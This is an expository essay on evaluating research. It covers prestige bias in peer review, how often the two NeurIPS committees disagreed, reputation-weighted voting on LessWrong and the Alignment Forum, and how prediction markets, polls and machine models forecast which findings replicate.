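The odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high if a paper had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if an author came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if one worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise the chance to 41%, and an author at one of those companies would raise it to 47%. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for famous authors runs from about 1.05 to 2.5. Average scores in the two groups were almost the same, so the names seem to have helped some papers at the expense of others. The experiment stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, so it can't show how many final decisions the names changed.

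Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, object to the statistics. If famous authors do write better papers, some of the difference in quality will go unmeasured, because two double-blind reviewers give only a rough estimate of quality. Single-blind reviewers may notice that difference by reading the paper, and the analysis will then treat it as an effect of the author's name. In simulations with no bias, a test designed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time could do so at least half the time. Stelmakh and colleagues say they are not trying to disprove the bias. Their objection does not apply to the Smith and Inoua experiment, where every reviewer read the same paper.

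Tomkins and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, with partly conflicting results. In one, an orthopaedics journal sent out an invented manuscript under the names of two past presidents of the surgeons' academy, and reviewers who saw the names were more favourable. In another, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. The system made little difference for authors from the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions, but those from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, such controlled studies are rare, usually cover one journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

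Comparisons between venues are weaker evidence, because venues differ in other ways. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that people new to a conference contributed a smaller share of its papers under single-blind review. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 1,051 articles in 28 economics journals, where the journals that showed reviewers the authors' names published more papers that later had little impact. If names predicted impact well, one would expect those journals to have published fewer such papers.

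The best-known study of prestige in peer review is ambiguous for another reason. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. Prestige may have helped those papers get accepted the first time, but a second set of reviewers might also have rejected many of them under the original names. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how often reviewers disagree about a paper when the names stay the same.

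### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to measure how often they would disagree. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the review that year. A week before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a crowd forecasting site for science and technology, was around 30%.

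The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Cortes won, but one question is not enough to compare experts with crowds. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, with only 22 in common, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) caution that the figure of one half is based on few papers, and estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and about 64% of the papers accepted by the first.

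The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and that each committee again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The rate falls to 16.0% if cases in which a committee had marked its own decision as a close call are not counted as disagreements. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

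The two NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 for oral or spotlight presentations, the other chose 25, and only 3 were on both lists, which was barely better than chance. A funder choosing a few projects out of hundreds has a similar task, although the committees also had to consider which talks would interest a broad audience.

The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, since authors knew they had two chances. NeurIPS reported that for 50 papers, the authors replied to reviewers only on the copy with the higher average score. If the other copy was rejected, that may be partly because its reviewers got no reply.

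No conference seems to have repeated the full experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements and estimates the disagreement rate at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. Huang's model separates each paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper. The actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably a little low.

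Individual reviewers agree with each other less than committees do, because a committee averages out some of its members' quirks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared pairs of papers at the same computer science venue. When one reviewer preferred the first paper, a different reviewer agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 review score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general generosity, and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, the other two parts were almost equal. Reviewers also notice different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the 2021 reviews into individual claims and found that only about a third of one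 committee's claims were also raised by the other. They estimate that one reviewer mentions about 6% of the issues that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise.

This would matter less to a funder if the scores were right on average. Cortes and Lawrence checked them against citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the review score and the logarithm of the number of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The weak correlation among accepted papers is partly to be expected, since they all scored fairly well and small differences in score can't predict much. Citations are also a questionable measure of merit. Still, reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

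Authors' names can make reviewers agree more. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that ratings of the same paper varied significantly more when reviewers didn't know who had written it. The extra agreement is useful if the name carries real information about the work, but if it only creates a halo effect, reviewers are sharing the same mistake. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared single-blind and double-blind review on 530 conference submissions. Single-blind review favoured more senior coauthors, but the two systems' lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, and part of that difference was ordinary noise. Noise is therefore a problem for funders, as well as bias towards famous authors.

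### Does standing predict accuracy?

Reputation would be a good way to choose among reviewers who disagree if eminent people were more accurate. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). Online workers earned money by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes under different incentives. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict the workers' output under 15 of these incentives.

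Academic rank, citations and working in the relevant field did not correlate with accuracy. The average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. As a group, the experts came closer to the right numbers than non-experts did, but they ranked the schemes no better. A funder choosing three papers out of ten needs to rank them correctly. Forecasters' effort, confidence and performance on another forecast all predicted accuracy to some extent.

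These results count against giving a professor's forecast extra weight just because she is a professor. But everyone in the expert group was already an expert, so the study can't show that expertise is worthless. Predicting how fast people press keys is also very different from judging a research programme, and specialists may have a greater advantage on technical questions that outsiders can't understand.

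Citations are also a doubtful guide to whether an individual finding is reliable. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used the results of three large replication projects covering psychology, economics, and papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than those that replicated. After a failed replication appeared, only 12% of new citations acknowledged it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is interesting.

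The replication projects were small, so a few famous papers could change their averages considerably. A much larger study did not find the same pattern. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi, in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (2023), used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of 14,126 psychology papers was to replicate. Neither a paper's citations nor the prestige of the author's university was related to the estimate, but authors with more publications and citations over their careers tended to write papers with higher estimates. The model predicts replication from a paper's text, so this is weaker evidence than real replications. It still suggests that an author's record is a better guide to whether a paper will replicate than the university's prestige or the paper's citations.

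### The case for deference

Deferring to someone else's judgment is quick. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months to get from 9,122 submissions to decisions, whereas the hypothetical contract on the monitoring tool needed more than two years. The process was cheap for the conference mainly because more than 8,000 reviewers worked unpaid, and a funder who follows someone else's verdict avoids even that cost. None of these experiments compares what panels and markets cost, but it is hard to see how anything could be cheaper than reading a trusted colleague's shortlist.

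Panels can also answer questions that nobody could write into a market contract. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether each paper was different enough from the usual submissions to have a major impact. All of them answered, but the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, and for accepted papers the correlation with later citations was 0.16. The experiments therefore support the claim that experts can give an opinion on importance, but provide little evidence that the opinion is accurate. With no market on the same question, a weak answer may still be the best one available.

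A reviewer gives reasons as well as a score, and the reasons may be the most valuable part of the review. A funder can learn what to check from an objection such as "the test data overlapped with the training data", and the authors can learn what to fix, which they can't learn from a price of 35 cents. Liu and colleagues used a language model to compare reviewers' concrete criticisms with the papers, and it classified only 18.2% of the criticisms as clearly refuted. The model was given the final versions, however, in which authors may have added material to answer the criticisms. A funder who defers to a reviewer without reading the reasons loses the benefit of them.

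The last argument is that someone who has been right ten times is more likely to be right again than a stranger, so ignoring past success wastes information. DellaVigna and Pope's results partly support this, since accuracy on one forecast helped to predict accuracy on others, but they do not support using rank or citations as a substitute for a record of accuracy. The psychology study gives some reason to think that authors with strong careers tend to write sounder papers, so the reviewers who were kinder to Smith may have been using a real signal. It is unclear whether that signal was strong enough to justify cutting the rejection rate from 48% to 23%.

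Even when an author's reputation is fair evidence, counting it repeatedly does harm. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of replicating based on its contents alone, and the author's record justifies raising that to 60%. Three reviewers see the name, find nothing decisive in the paper and each report 60%. A funder who treats these reports as three independent pieces of evidence will multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and arrive at 77%. She would do better to hide the name from the reviewers and then adjust for the author's record once herself.

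### Votes and reputation in alignment research

Alignment research has no published equivalent of these experiments. Many alignment papers are submitted to machine-learning conferences, so the NeurIPS results apply to them as much as to other machine-learning papers. Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong and its companion site for technical alignment work, the Alignment Forum, where weighted votes help determine what people read.

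Votes for a LessWrong post add to its author's karma, which gives the author's own votes more weight. Users favored by high-karma voters therefore gain influence over how later posts are scored. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score, based on its members' votes, so that the wider LessWrong readership doesn't decide what counts as good technical work.

Vote weight rises slowly with karma under this formula. A strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma counts less than three times as much as one from a user with 1,000. Eminent people on the site therefore probably get most of their influence from what other voters think of them. Readers normally see the author's name and the current score before they vote, like reviewers who know the author and the earlier verdicts. LessWrong also lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is a good contribution and whether they agree with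 it. This helps separate quality from agreement, but a famous name can affect both votes.

LessWrong has held an annual review since 2019. Near the end of each year, users nominate posts from the previous year, write reviews of how well they have held up, and vote on them again. Each additional unit of support for a post uses more of a voter's budget than the last, so voters have a reason to spread their support and save strong votes for the posts they care about most. Some authors review their own posts.

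The delay gives people time to try an idea, find a mistake or forget the post, and few journals ask their reviewers to look again after a year. But the second judgement comes from largely the same community, which may have kept its mistakes as well as its insights. Posts also need nominations, so an important post that everybody ignored the first time is likely to be left out again. This makes the review better at demoting overrated posts than at rescuing neglected ones. Comparing a post's early karma with its review votes would show whether opinion had lasted, but not whether it was right.

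The more serious worries about deference in alignment research rest on the impressions of people in the field. Some fear a loop in which research counts as good if high-status researchers approve of it, and people gain status by doing that kind of research and sharing the approved beliefs. One researcher recalled persuading people that a premise was true and that it implied a conclusion, yet they still rejected the conclusion when it was unpopular. Some of the people reporting these impressions have old disagreements to pursue, and nobody has counted how often such things happen. Not everyone who raises the worry objects to status itself. One of them argued that prestige motivates much useful progress, and that the danger is prestige becoming less tied to usefulness.

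Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was among the first to work on alignment, has often complained, according to other people, that the field has no way of recognising good research that satisfies him except for him to read and judge it himself, which can't work for a growing field. One reply was that Yudkowsky and two other researchers with similarly strict standards had recently spent little time assessing research, so a shortage of their verdicts was unlikely to be holding the field back. If the complaint is accurate, the only method that satisfies him is an extreme form of reputation weighting, in which one judge has all the weight. No one has published a test of how consistently he would rate the same work twice, or how his ratings compare with later results.

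One proposed remedy is to hold competitions in which judges compare two anonymous alignment proposals point by point. The experiment with Smith and Inoua is a good reason to hide the names, but anonymity may be hard to preserve among a few hundred people who know one another's projects. Even in larger fields, according to work that Tomkins and colleagues cite, software could identify who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications.

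A large alignment funder could measure how consistently it judges applications at modest cost. If AISI sent a random tenth of its 800 or so applications to a second panel, it would have about 80 pairs of verdicts. It funds fewer than 8% of applications, so each panel would pick only about six of the 80, too few to show how much their choices overlapped. Comparing the panels' scores would be more informative. With 80 pairs, a correlation like the 0.55 that NeurIPS found in 2014 would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is precise enough to distinguish panels that mostly agree from panels that hardly agree. To learn whether either panel was right, AISI would also have to record what the panels expected of each project and later compare that with the results.

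## Field tests: forecasting which findings replicate

Since 2012, economists and psychologists have collected researchers' forecasts of whether published findings would replicate and compared them with the results of new experiments. These comparisons provide the largest body of evidence on prediction markets in science. Nearly all of it comes from the social and behavioural sciences, where a team can often repeat an experiment within a few months.

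### How a replication market works

Two teams usually divide the work. The team that runs the replications selects papers by rules such as journal and year, picks one key result from each, and designs a new experiment as close to the original as possible, usually with more participants. The original authors can comment on the design before anyone collects data.

The other team recruits forecasters, mostly academics, through mailing lists, blogs and social media. The forecasters can read the original papers and the plans for the replications. They first estimate, in a survey, the probability that each finding will replicate. Then they trade for about two weeks with money from the organisers, against an automated trader that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule.

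*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on replications of 44 psychology studies, 23 in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014. The traders, 47 in the first set and 45 in the second, ranged from graduate students to professors, and each received $100 to trade with. A contract paid $1 if the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) A trader who staked all $100 on one study could move its price from 50 cents to 82 cents. Nobody could bet on a replication they were working on, and the few teams that already knew their results agreed to keep them secret until trading closed.

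These forecasts were cheap. The stakes for everyone who signed up and the automated trader's maximum possible loss total about $13,000, or $300 per study, excluding the cost of the replications.

A price of 55 cents does not mean a 55% chance that the original claim is true, because a replication can miss a real effect or find one that isn't there. Suppose the replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p is the probability that the effect is real, the price should be

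0.90p + 0.05(1 − p),

so a price of 0.55 implies that p is about 59%. A successful replication would then raise p to 96%, and a failed one would lower it to 13%. Dreber and colleagues made this calculation for each study and extended it back to the time before the original experiment. By their estimates, the median hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it and 56% after the published result. Both figures are probably too high, because the market prices were.

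### The first results

Of the 41 replications that were finished in time, 16 succeeded and 25 failed. Counting any price above 50 cents as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29, or 71%. That is significantly better than tossing a coin, but a forecaster who predicted failure every time would have been right about 25, or 61%. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), calculates that the markets' advantage over this blanket pessimism could easily be chance. He also found that the two sets of markets performed very differently, with 20 of 22 forecasts right in the first and 10 of 19 in the second. (His count gives the markets one more correct forecast than the original paper does.)

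Predicting that every study will fail doesn't help a funder choose between papers, but she could have used the market prices to rank them. On average, a study priced 10 cents higher than another was 10 percentage points more likely to replicate. The prices were too optimistic as probabilities, since the replication rate was on average about 17 points lower than the price. The prices implied that 55% of the studies would replicate, and 39% did.

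### Five projects, 131 findings

*Predicting replicability* pools these markets with those from three later projects. The Experimental Economics Replication Project repeated experiments from two leading economics journals, Many Labs 2 repeated psychology experiments at many sites, and the Social Science Replication Project repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. About half of the 103 pooled findings replicated.

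*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth set. Students at the University of Hong Kong, some later joined by early-career researchers, repeated classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. The original articles had a median of 1,039 citations. Each trader had $50. There were 64 traders in the first round and 50 in the second.

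The table compares the share of outcomes each method forecast correctly with the share someone would get right by always predicting the more common outcome.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Always the commoner outcome | Market | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
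| Social Science (*Science* and *Nature*) | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Hong Kong classics | 28 | 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |

On the pool of 103, the markets were right 73% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 80%. With the Hong Kong studies included, they were right on 93 of 131 findings, or 71%. Predicting success every time would have been right about half the time. Someone who knew in advance which outcome would be more common in each project, and always predicted it, would have been right on 78, or 60%. The markets therefore provide information about which findings will replicate, though a single project is too small to show this reliably. In economics, they did no better than predicting success every time.

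The Hong Kong results illustrate the uncertainty. The markets were right about 18 of the 28 findings, or 64%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 79%. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they advise readers to combine their results with those of similar studies.

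The markets predicted failures more accurately than successes. In the pool of 103, they were right about 28 of the 31 failures they predicted but only 47 of the 72 successes. They also overestimated how many findings would replicate. The average price of 63 cents implied a replication rate of 63%, but the actual rate was 49%. In Hong Kong, the markets predicted a rate of 70%, and the actual rate was 57%. A high price is therefore only a weak reason to rely on a finding, though a low price is a good reason to doubt one.

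Some of those errors may come from the replications rather than the markets. The first two projects used samples large enough to detect the original effect, but published effects tend to be exaggerated, and a sample of that size can easily miss a smaller one. The later two projects used more sensitive designs. The markets correctly predicted 67% of the outcomes in the first two projects and 80% in the later two. The papers and traders also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

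Markets have also done badly outside this pool. When 39 people traded on new experiments in NGS2, a research programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), neither the market prices nor a survey predicted the results well.

### 3,000 papers, 37 checks

DARPA later funded a much larger test, the SCORE programme, which aimed to assign confidence scores to thousands of social and behavioural science papers. Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of them.

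Replication Markets, one of the teams, used surveys and markets. According to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), an advertisement for volunteers, forecasters traded play money, and the most accurate would share more than $100,000 in prizes. Each market opened at a price based on the original study's p-value. Charles Twardy, the project's leader, writes in *Replication Markets* that this simple rule had been right 60–70% of the time, so traders started from a reasonable forecast. Most of the papers would never be replicated, so the team also used methods that reward forecasters without waiting for a replication.

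The other team, repliCATS, used structured discussion. Forecasters assessed a claim, discussed it as a group and then assessed it again. They also wrote down their reasons. The team combined their judgements mathematically.

Mody and colleagues compared the forecasts with 37 independent replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. Across several measures, the markets run by Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%, with a range of 68% to 76%. The discussion groups run by repliCATS had a median accuracy of 68%, with a range of 59% to 78%. The two teams ranked the papers equally well. Each would have scored a randomly chosen paper that replicated above a randomly chosen paper that didn't about 76% of the time.

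Sources disagree about each team's best figure. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 78% for Replication Markets and 76% for repliCATS, whereas the ranges in the preprint's abstract imply the reverse. The discrepancy matters little, because with 37 papers, a single paper changes the figure by 2.7 percentage points. Choosing the best of many results also tends to overstate performance, and *repliCATS-SCORE* lists 38 ways of combining the groups' judgements.

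With 37 papers, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 73% runs from about 57% to 85%. Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers in the same programme, and 49% of the papers replicated. If the 37 papers replicated at a similar rate, always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time, and both teams probably did better than that. But the test cannot show whether markets or discussion groups are more accurate. It is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the other 2,963 forecasts, although the same methods produced them.

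### Betting compared with asking

The five smaller projects allow a comparison between each market and a plain average of its traders' survey answers. In the pool of 103 findings, the markets correctly predicted 75 outcomes and the survey averages 68, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). In Hong Kong, both correctly predicted 18 of 28.

For a funder who needs a ranking, the correlation with outcomes is more relevant. In the pooled data it was 0.581 for market prices (95% interval 0.44 to 0.70) and 0.564 for poll averages (0.42 to 0.68). Prices and poll averages also correlated with each other at 0.85, so the survey respondents evidently already had most of the information later reflected in market prices.

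The market had a lower absolute error (the average distance between the forecast and the outcome) than the poll, 0.384 compared with 0.423, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. This is the best evidence that trading helped, but the measure rewards overstatement. Someone who believes that a finding has a 60% chance of replicating can expect an absolute error of 0.48 if she says 60%, but only 0.40 if she says 100%. Market prices were more extreme than poll averages, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not the traders knew more.

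*Predicting replicability* contains a way to check this. It rounded each survey answer to yes or no and used the share of yes answers as the forecast. This reduced the poll's absolute error to 0.39, nearly the same as the market's, without adding any new information.

The gap between markets and polls is smaller on the Brier score, which does not reward overstatement. A conference poster by Gordon (2019) gives 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the polls on the same 103 findings, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. In Hong Kong the scores were 0.22 and 0.24, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.415), although the absolute errors differed more clearly. Trading probably helps a little, since the market has rarely done worse than the poll, but an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 would seldom change which papers a funder picks.

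Polls may be better than markets for some questions. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (2019), the markets were better at forecasting whether a finding would replicate, but the survey was better at forecasting how large the new effect would be relative to the original. A funder extending a piece of research often cares how large an effect is, not just whether it exists.

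The design of these studies may favour either method. Everyone answered the survey first, so people who expected to bet later may have taken more care over it than they would over an ordinary questionnaire. The survey may also have helped the market, because traders had already thought about every finding. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend randomising the order in future studies.

Betting may have added so little because most traders brought opinions they already held, as the speed of the markets suggests. About 65% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading, and 90% came within a week. Later trades moved prices without consistently improving them. Traders had $50 or $100 to spread across a dozen or more studies, so they had little reason to spend a day reanalysing one of them. These experiments show that small markets perform much like polls, but they did not test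 Hanson's claim that large markets would pay for new research.

### Weighting forecasters by track record

A plain average gives every forecaster equal weight, even if some are better than others. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events, either by trading in prediction markets or by answering polls alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. But the team polls beat the markets after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and adjusted the averages to correct for over- or underconfidence.

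This is a form of reputation weighting based only on the accuracy of earlier forecasts. A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared small groups of forecasters who had excellent records to larger groups of ordinary forecasters. The small groups were more accurate, and it made little difference whether they traded or answered polls.

These experiments separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people better than the replication studies do, because forecasters were randomly assigned to trade or answer polls. Geopolitical questions also often settle within months, an advantage research evaluators usually lack, so forecasters built up records on dozens of them. Replication forecasters could not build such records because their markets, as Twardy notes, were single events with no feedback or opportunity to learn.

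### A rule based on p-values

Markets and polls both need dozens of willing experts. Schimmack argues that the p-value in the original paper predicts replication nearly as well.

If an experiment just reaches p = 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is exactly right, an identical experiment has only a 50% chance of reaching p = 0.05 again. If the original reached p = 0.005, that chance is 80%. In practice the chances are lower, because journals prefer significant results, which makes lucky overestimates more likely to be published. Results that barely reached significance are the most likely to have done so by luck.

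In the pool of 103 findings, those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) turns this into a rule that predicts success if the p-value is below 0.005 and failure otherwise. The rule was right about 74 of the 103 findings, compared with 75 for the markets. Its predictions of failure were right less often than the markets' (72% against 90%), and its predictions of success were right slightly more often (71% against 65%).

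The rule and the markets nearly tied overall, but their results differed by field. In social psychology, the rule correctly predicted 44 of 54 outcomes and the markets 41. For the other 49 findings, from cognitive psychology and economics, the rule correctly predicted 30 and the markets 34, while predicting that every finding would replicate would have been correct for 32. The cut-off of 0.005 came from an earlier proposal for stricter standards of significance, so nobody had tuned it to these results, but it might still do worse in a new field.

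Schimmack's own analysis shows that the market price and the p-value each help predict the outcome even when the other is known. The traders evidently knew something about the papers beyond the strength of the evidence. Twardy thought that combining such sources should make 80–90% accuracy possible. Replication Markets combined them by opening its markets at prices based on p-values, but its median accuracy was only 73%. The test was small and used different papers, but it showed no sign of a large gain.

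Traders can also overlook evidence. One of the Many Labs 2 experiments tested whether asking people about their marriage first changes how they rate their satisfaction with life. Traders put the chance of replication at 72%, but the replication failed. Years earlier, Schimmack and a colleague had combined the existing studies and found that the original result was unusual and the real effect much smaller. When a finding already has several follow-up studies, combining them may predict the next result better than a market does.

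People with little training can use the same information. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 well-known findings and were right 59% of the time. When the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was, this rose to 67%. These figures are hard to compare with the experts' because the sets of findings differed, but much of what experts know about replicability seems simple enough to tell a layperson.

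To show that a market adds something, researchers should therefore compare its forecasts with those from a rule like this. Many machine-learning papers report benchmark scores without p-values, so an alignment funder would need a different simple rule, perhaps based on sample sizes or the number of models tested.

### Machine forecasters

SCORE paid three teams to build computer systems that forecast replication by reading the whole paper. Their methods, described by Sarah Rajtmajer and colleagues in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, included simulated markets of trading programs, models based on measurable features of a paper, and analysis of the structure of its arguments. The systems learned to imitate human experts' forecasts with modest success, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

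Older evidence that an author's record predicts replicability also looks weaker than it did. It came from a text-based model used by Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found duplicate papers in the model's training data and showed that its predictions were related to writing style, which has no obvious effect on whether a finding is true. Successful authors may simply write in a style that the model associates with replicable work.

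The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025 to see whether newer systems could do better. Teams received the outcomes of past replications and gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with known outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

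In the first round the scores were almost useless, with the top-scoring fifth of claims replicating only four percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. In the second round, 78% of the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom fifth. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and the best models matched some earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate and beat others.

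The third round was a harder test because its claims came from a different replication project, on health behaviour. The models still ranked the claims fairly well: the Center for Open Science reports that 61% of the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom fifth. But the probabilities were often wrong, especially when the models were most confident. Teams had seen the outcomes of the earlier rounds and may have expected a similar share of claims to replicate, but the actual share was about ten percentage points lower. A funder who moved such a model from psychology to alignment research could misjudge the replication rate by even more.

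These figures are for each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, so they overstate how well a funder would do by picking a model in advance. The improvement from the first round to the second is still large. Machines that can process a paper in minutes don't need to be much better than experts to be useful, because they could score every paper in a field and help experts decide which ones to examine.

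People and programs can also trade together. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on the outcomes of 402 replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. In April 2023, 97 researchers joined the programs in 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Each program started with $500, and each person had $25 to invest per market.

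Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that, with a few exceptions, these hybrid markets matched or outperformed markets containing only programs. No type of market consistently had the lowest average absolute error. In psychology, people trading alone had an error of 0.378, compared with 0.523 for the hybrid market. In economics the two were practically equal, at 0.414 and 0.411. Programs alone did better in marketing and education, and the hybrid did best in sociology and political science.

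With five claims per field and no confidence intervals, these differences may be noise. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, made a more damaging criticism with the help of language models. They pointed out that in the markets without people, all prices fell between about 0.62 and 0.76. The programs therefore predicted that all 30 claims would replicate. A forecaster that gives nearly the same answer every time is easy to beat, so beating it is weak evidence about whether people and capable machines would forecast better together.

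### Markets and panels on the same claims

None of these studies compares a market with a reputation-weighted verdict on the same claims. Dreber and colleagues came closest. They asked forecasters to rate their knowledge of each topic from 1 to 5 and used the ratings as weights. The weighted poll was right about 20 of 40 findings, compared with 23 for the unweighted poll and 28 for the market. The weighting did not help, but a difference of three findings is too small to show that it did harm, and self-rated knowledge is different from reputation among colleagues.

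These projects also allow a cruder comparison, between markets and peer review. Every paper had passed peer review, often at a leading journal, yet about half of the findings failed to replicate. Market prices distinguished between these approved papers. This does not show that markets evaluate research better than reviewers do, because nobody replicated the papers that the journals rejected, which might have done much worse, and editors had not asked reviewers for a probability of replication.

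Perhaps the most encouraging result for supporters of panels comes from the repliCATS discussion groups. Their members exchanged reasons as a panel does, gave numerical estimates, and ranked the 37 papers as accurately as the markets did. A funder who wants written reasons may not have to lose much accuracy to get them. It is still unknown whether a panel dominated by its most eminent member would do as well.

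Even a perfect forecast of replication would cover only part of a paper's quality. SCORE also tested whether other researchers could get the same result from the same data, and whether the result survived other reasonable analyses. When researchers repeated the original analyses for 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result 74% of the time. For a separate set of 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose their own way to answer the original question with the original data. Their estimates were very close to the published one in 34% of the analyses, though 74% reached the same conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that Abatayo and colleagues found the programme's measures of credibility only weakly related to one another. A funder who had only replication forecasts would therefore know little about how a paper would do on the other tests.

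## Markets on research quality, and how to settle them

The replication markets could pay out because somebody repeated the experiments. No experiment can settle whether a paper is important or a department is good, so a market on quality needs another way to decide which bets won. In the two tests closest to ranking research, a panel of experts made that decision.

### Betting on chemistry departments

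UK funding bodies grade university research every few years and use the grades to divide up public money. In the 2014 round, called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels rated work from 4* (world-leading) down to unclassified. Publications made up 65% of a department's overall grade, effects outside academia 20% and research environment 15%. Estimates of the exercise's cost range from almost £60 million to about £250 million, and critics doubted that the panels would tell academics much they didn't already know about which departments were good.

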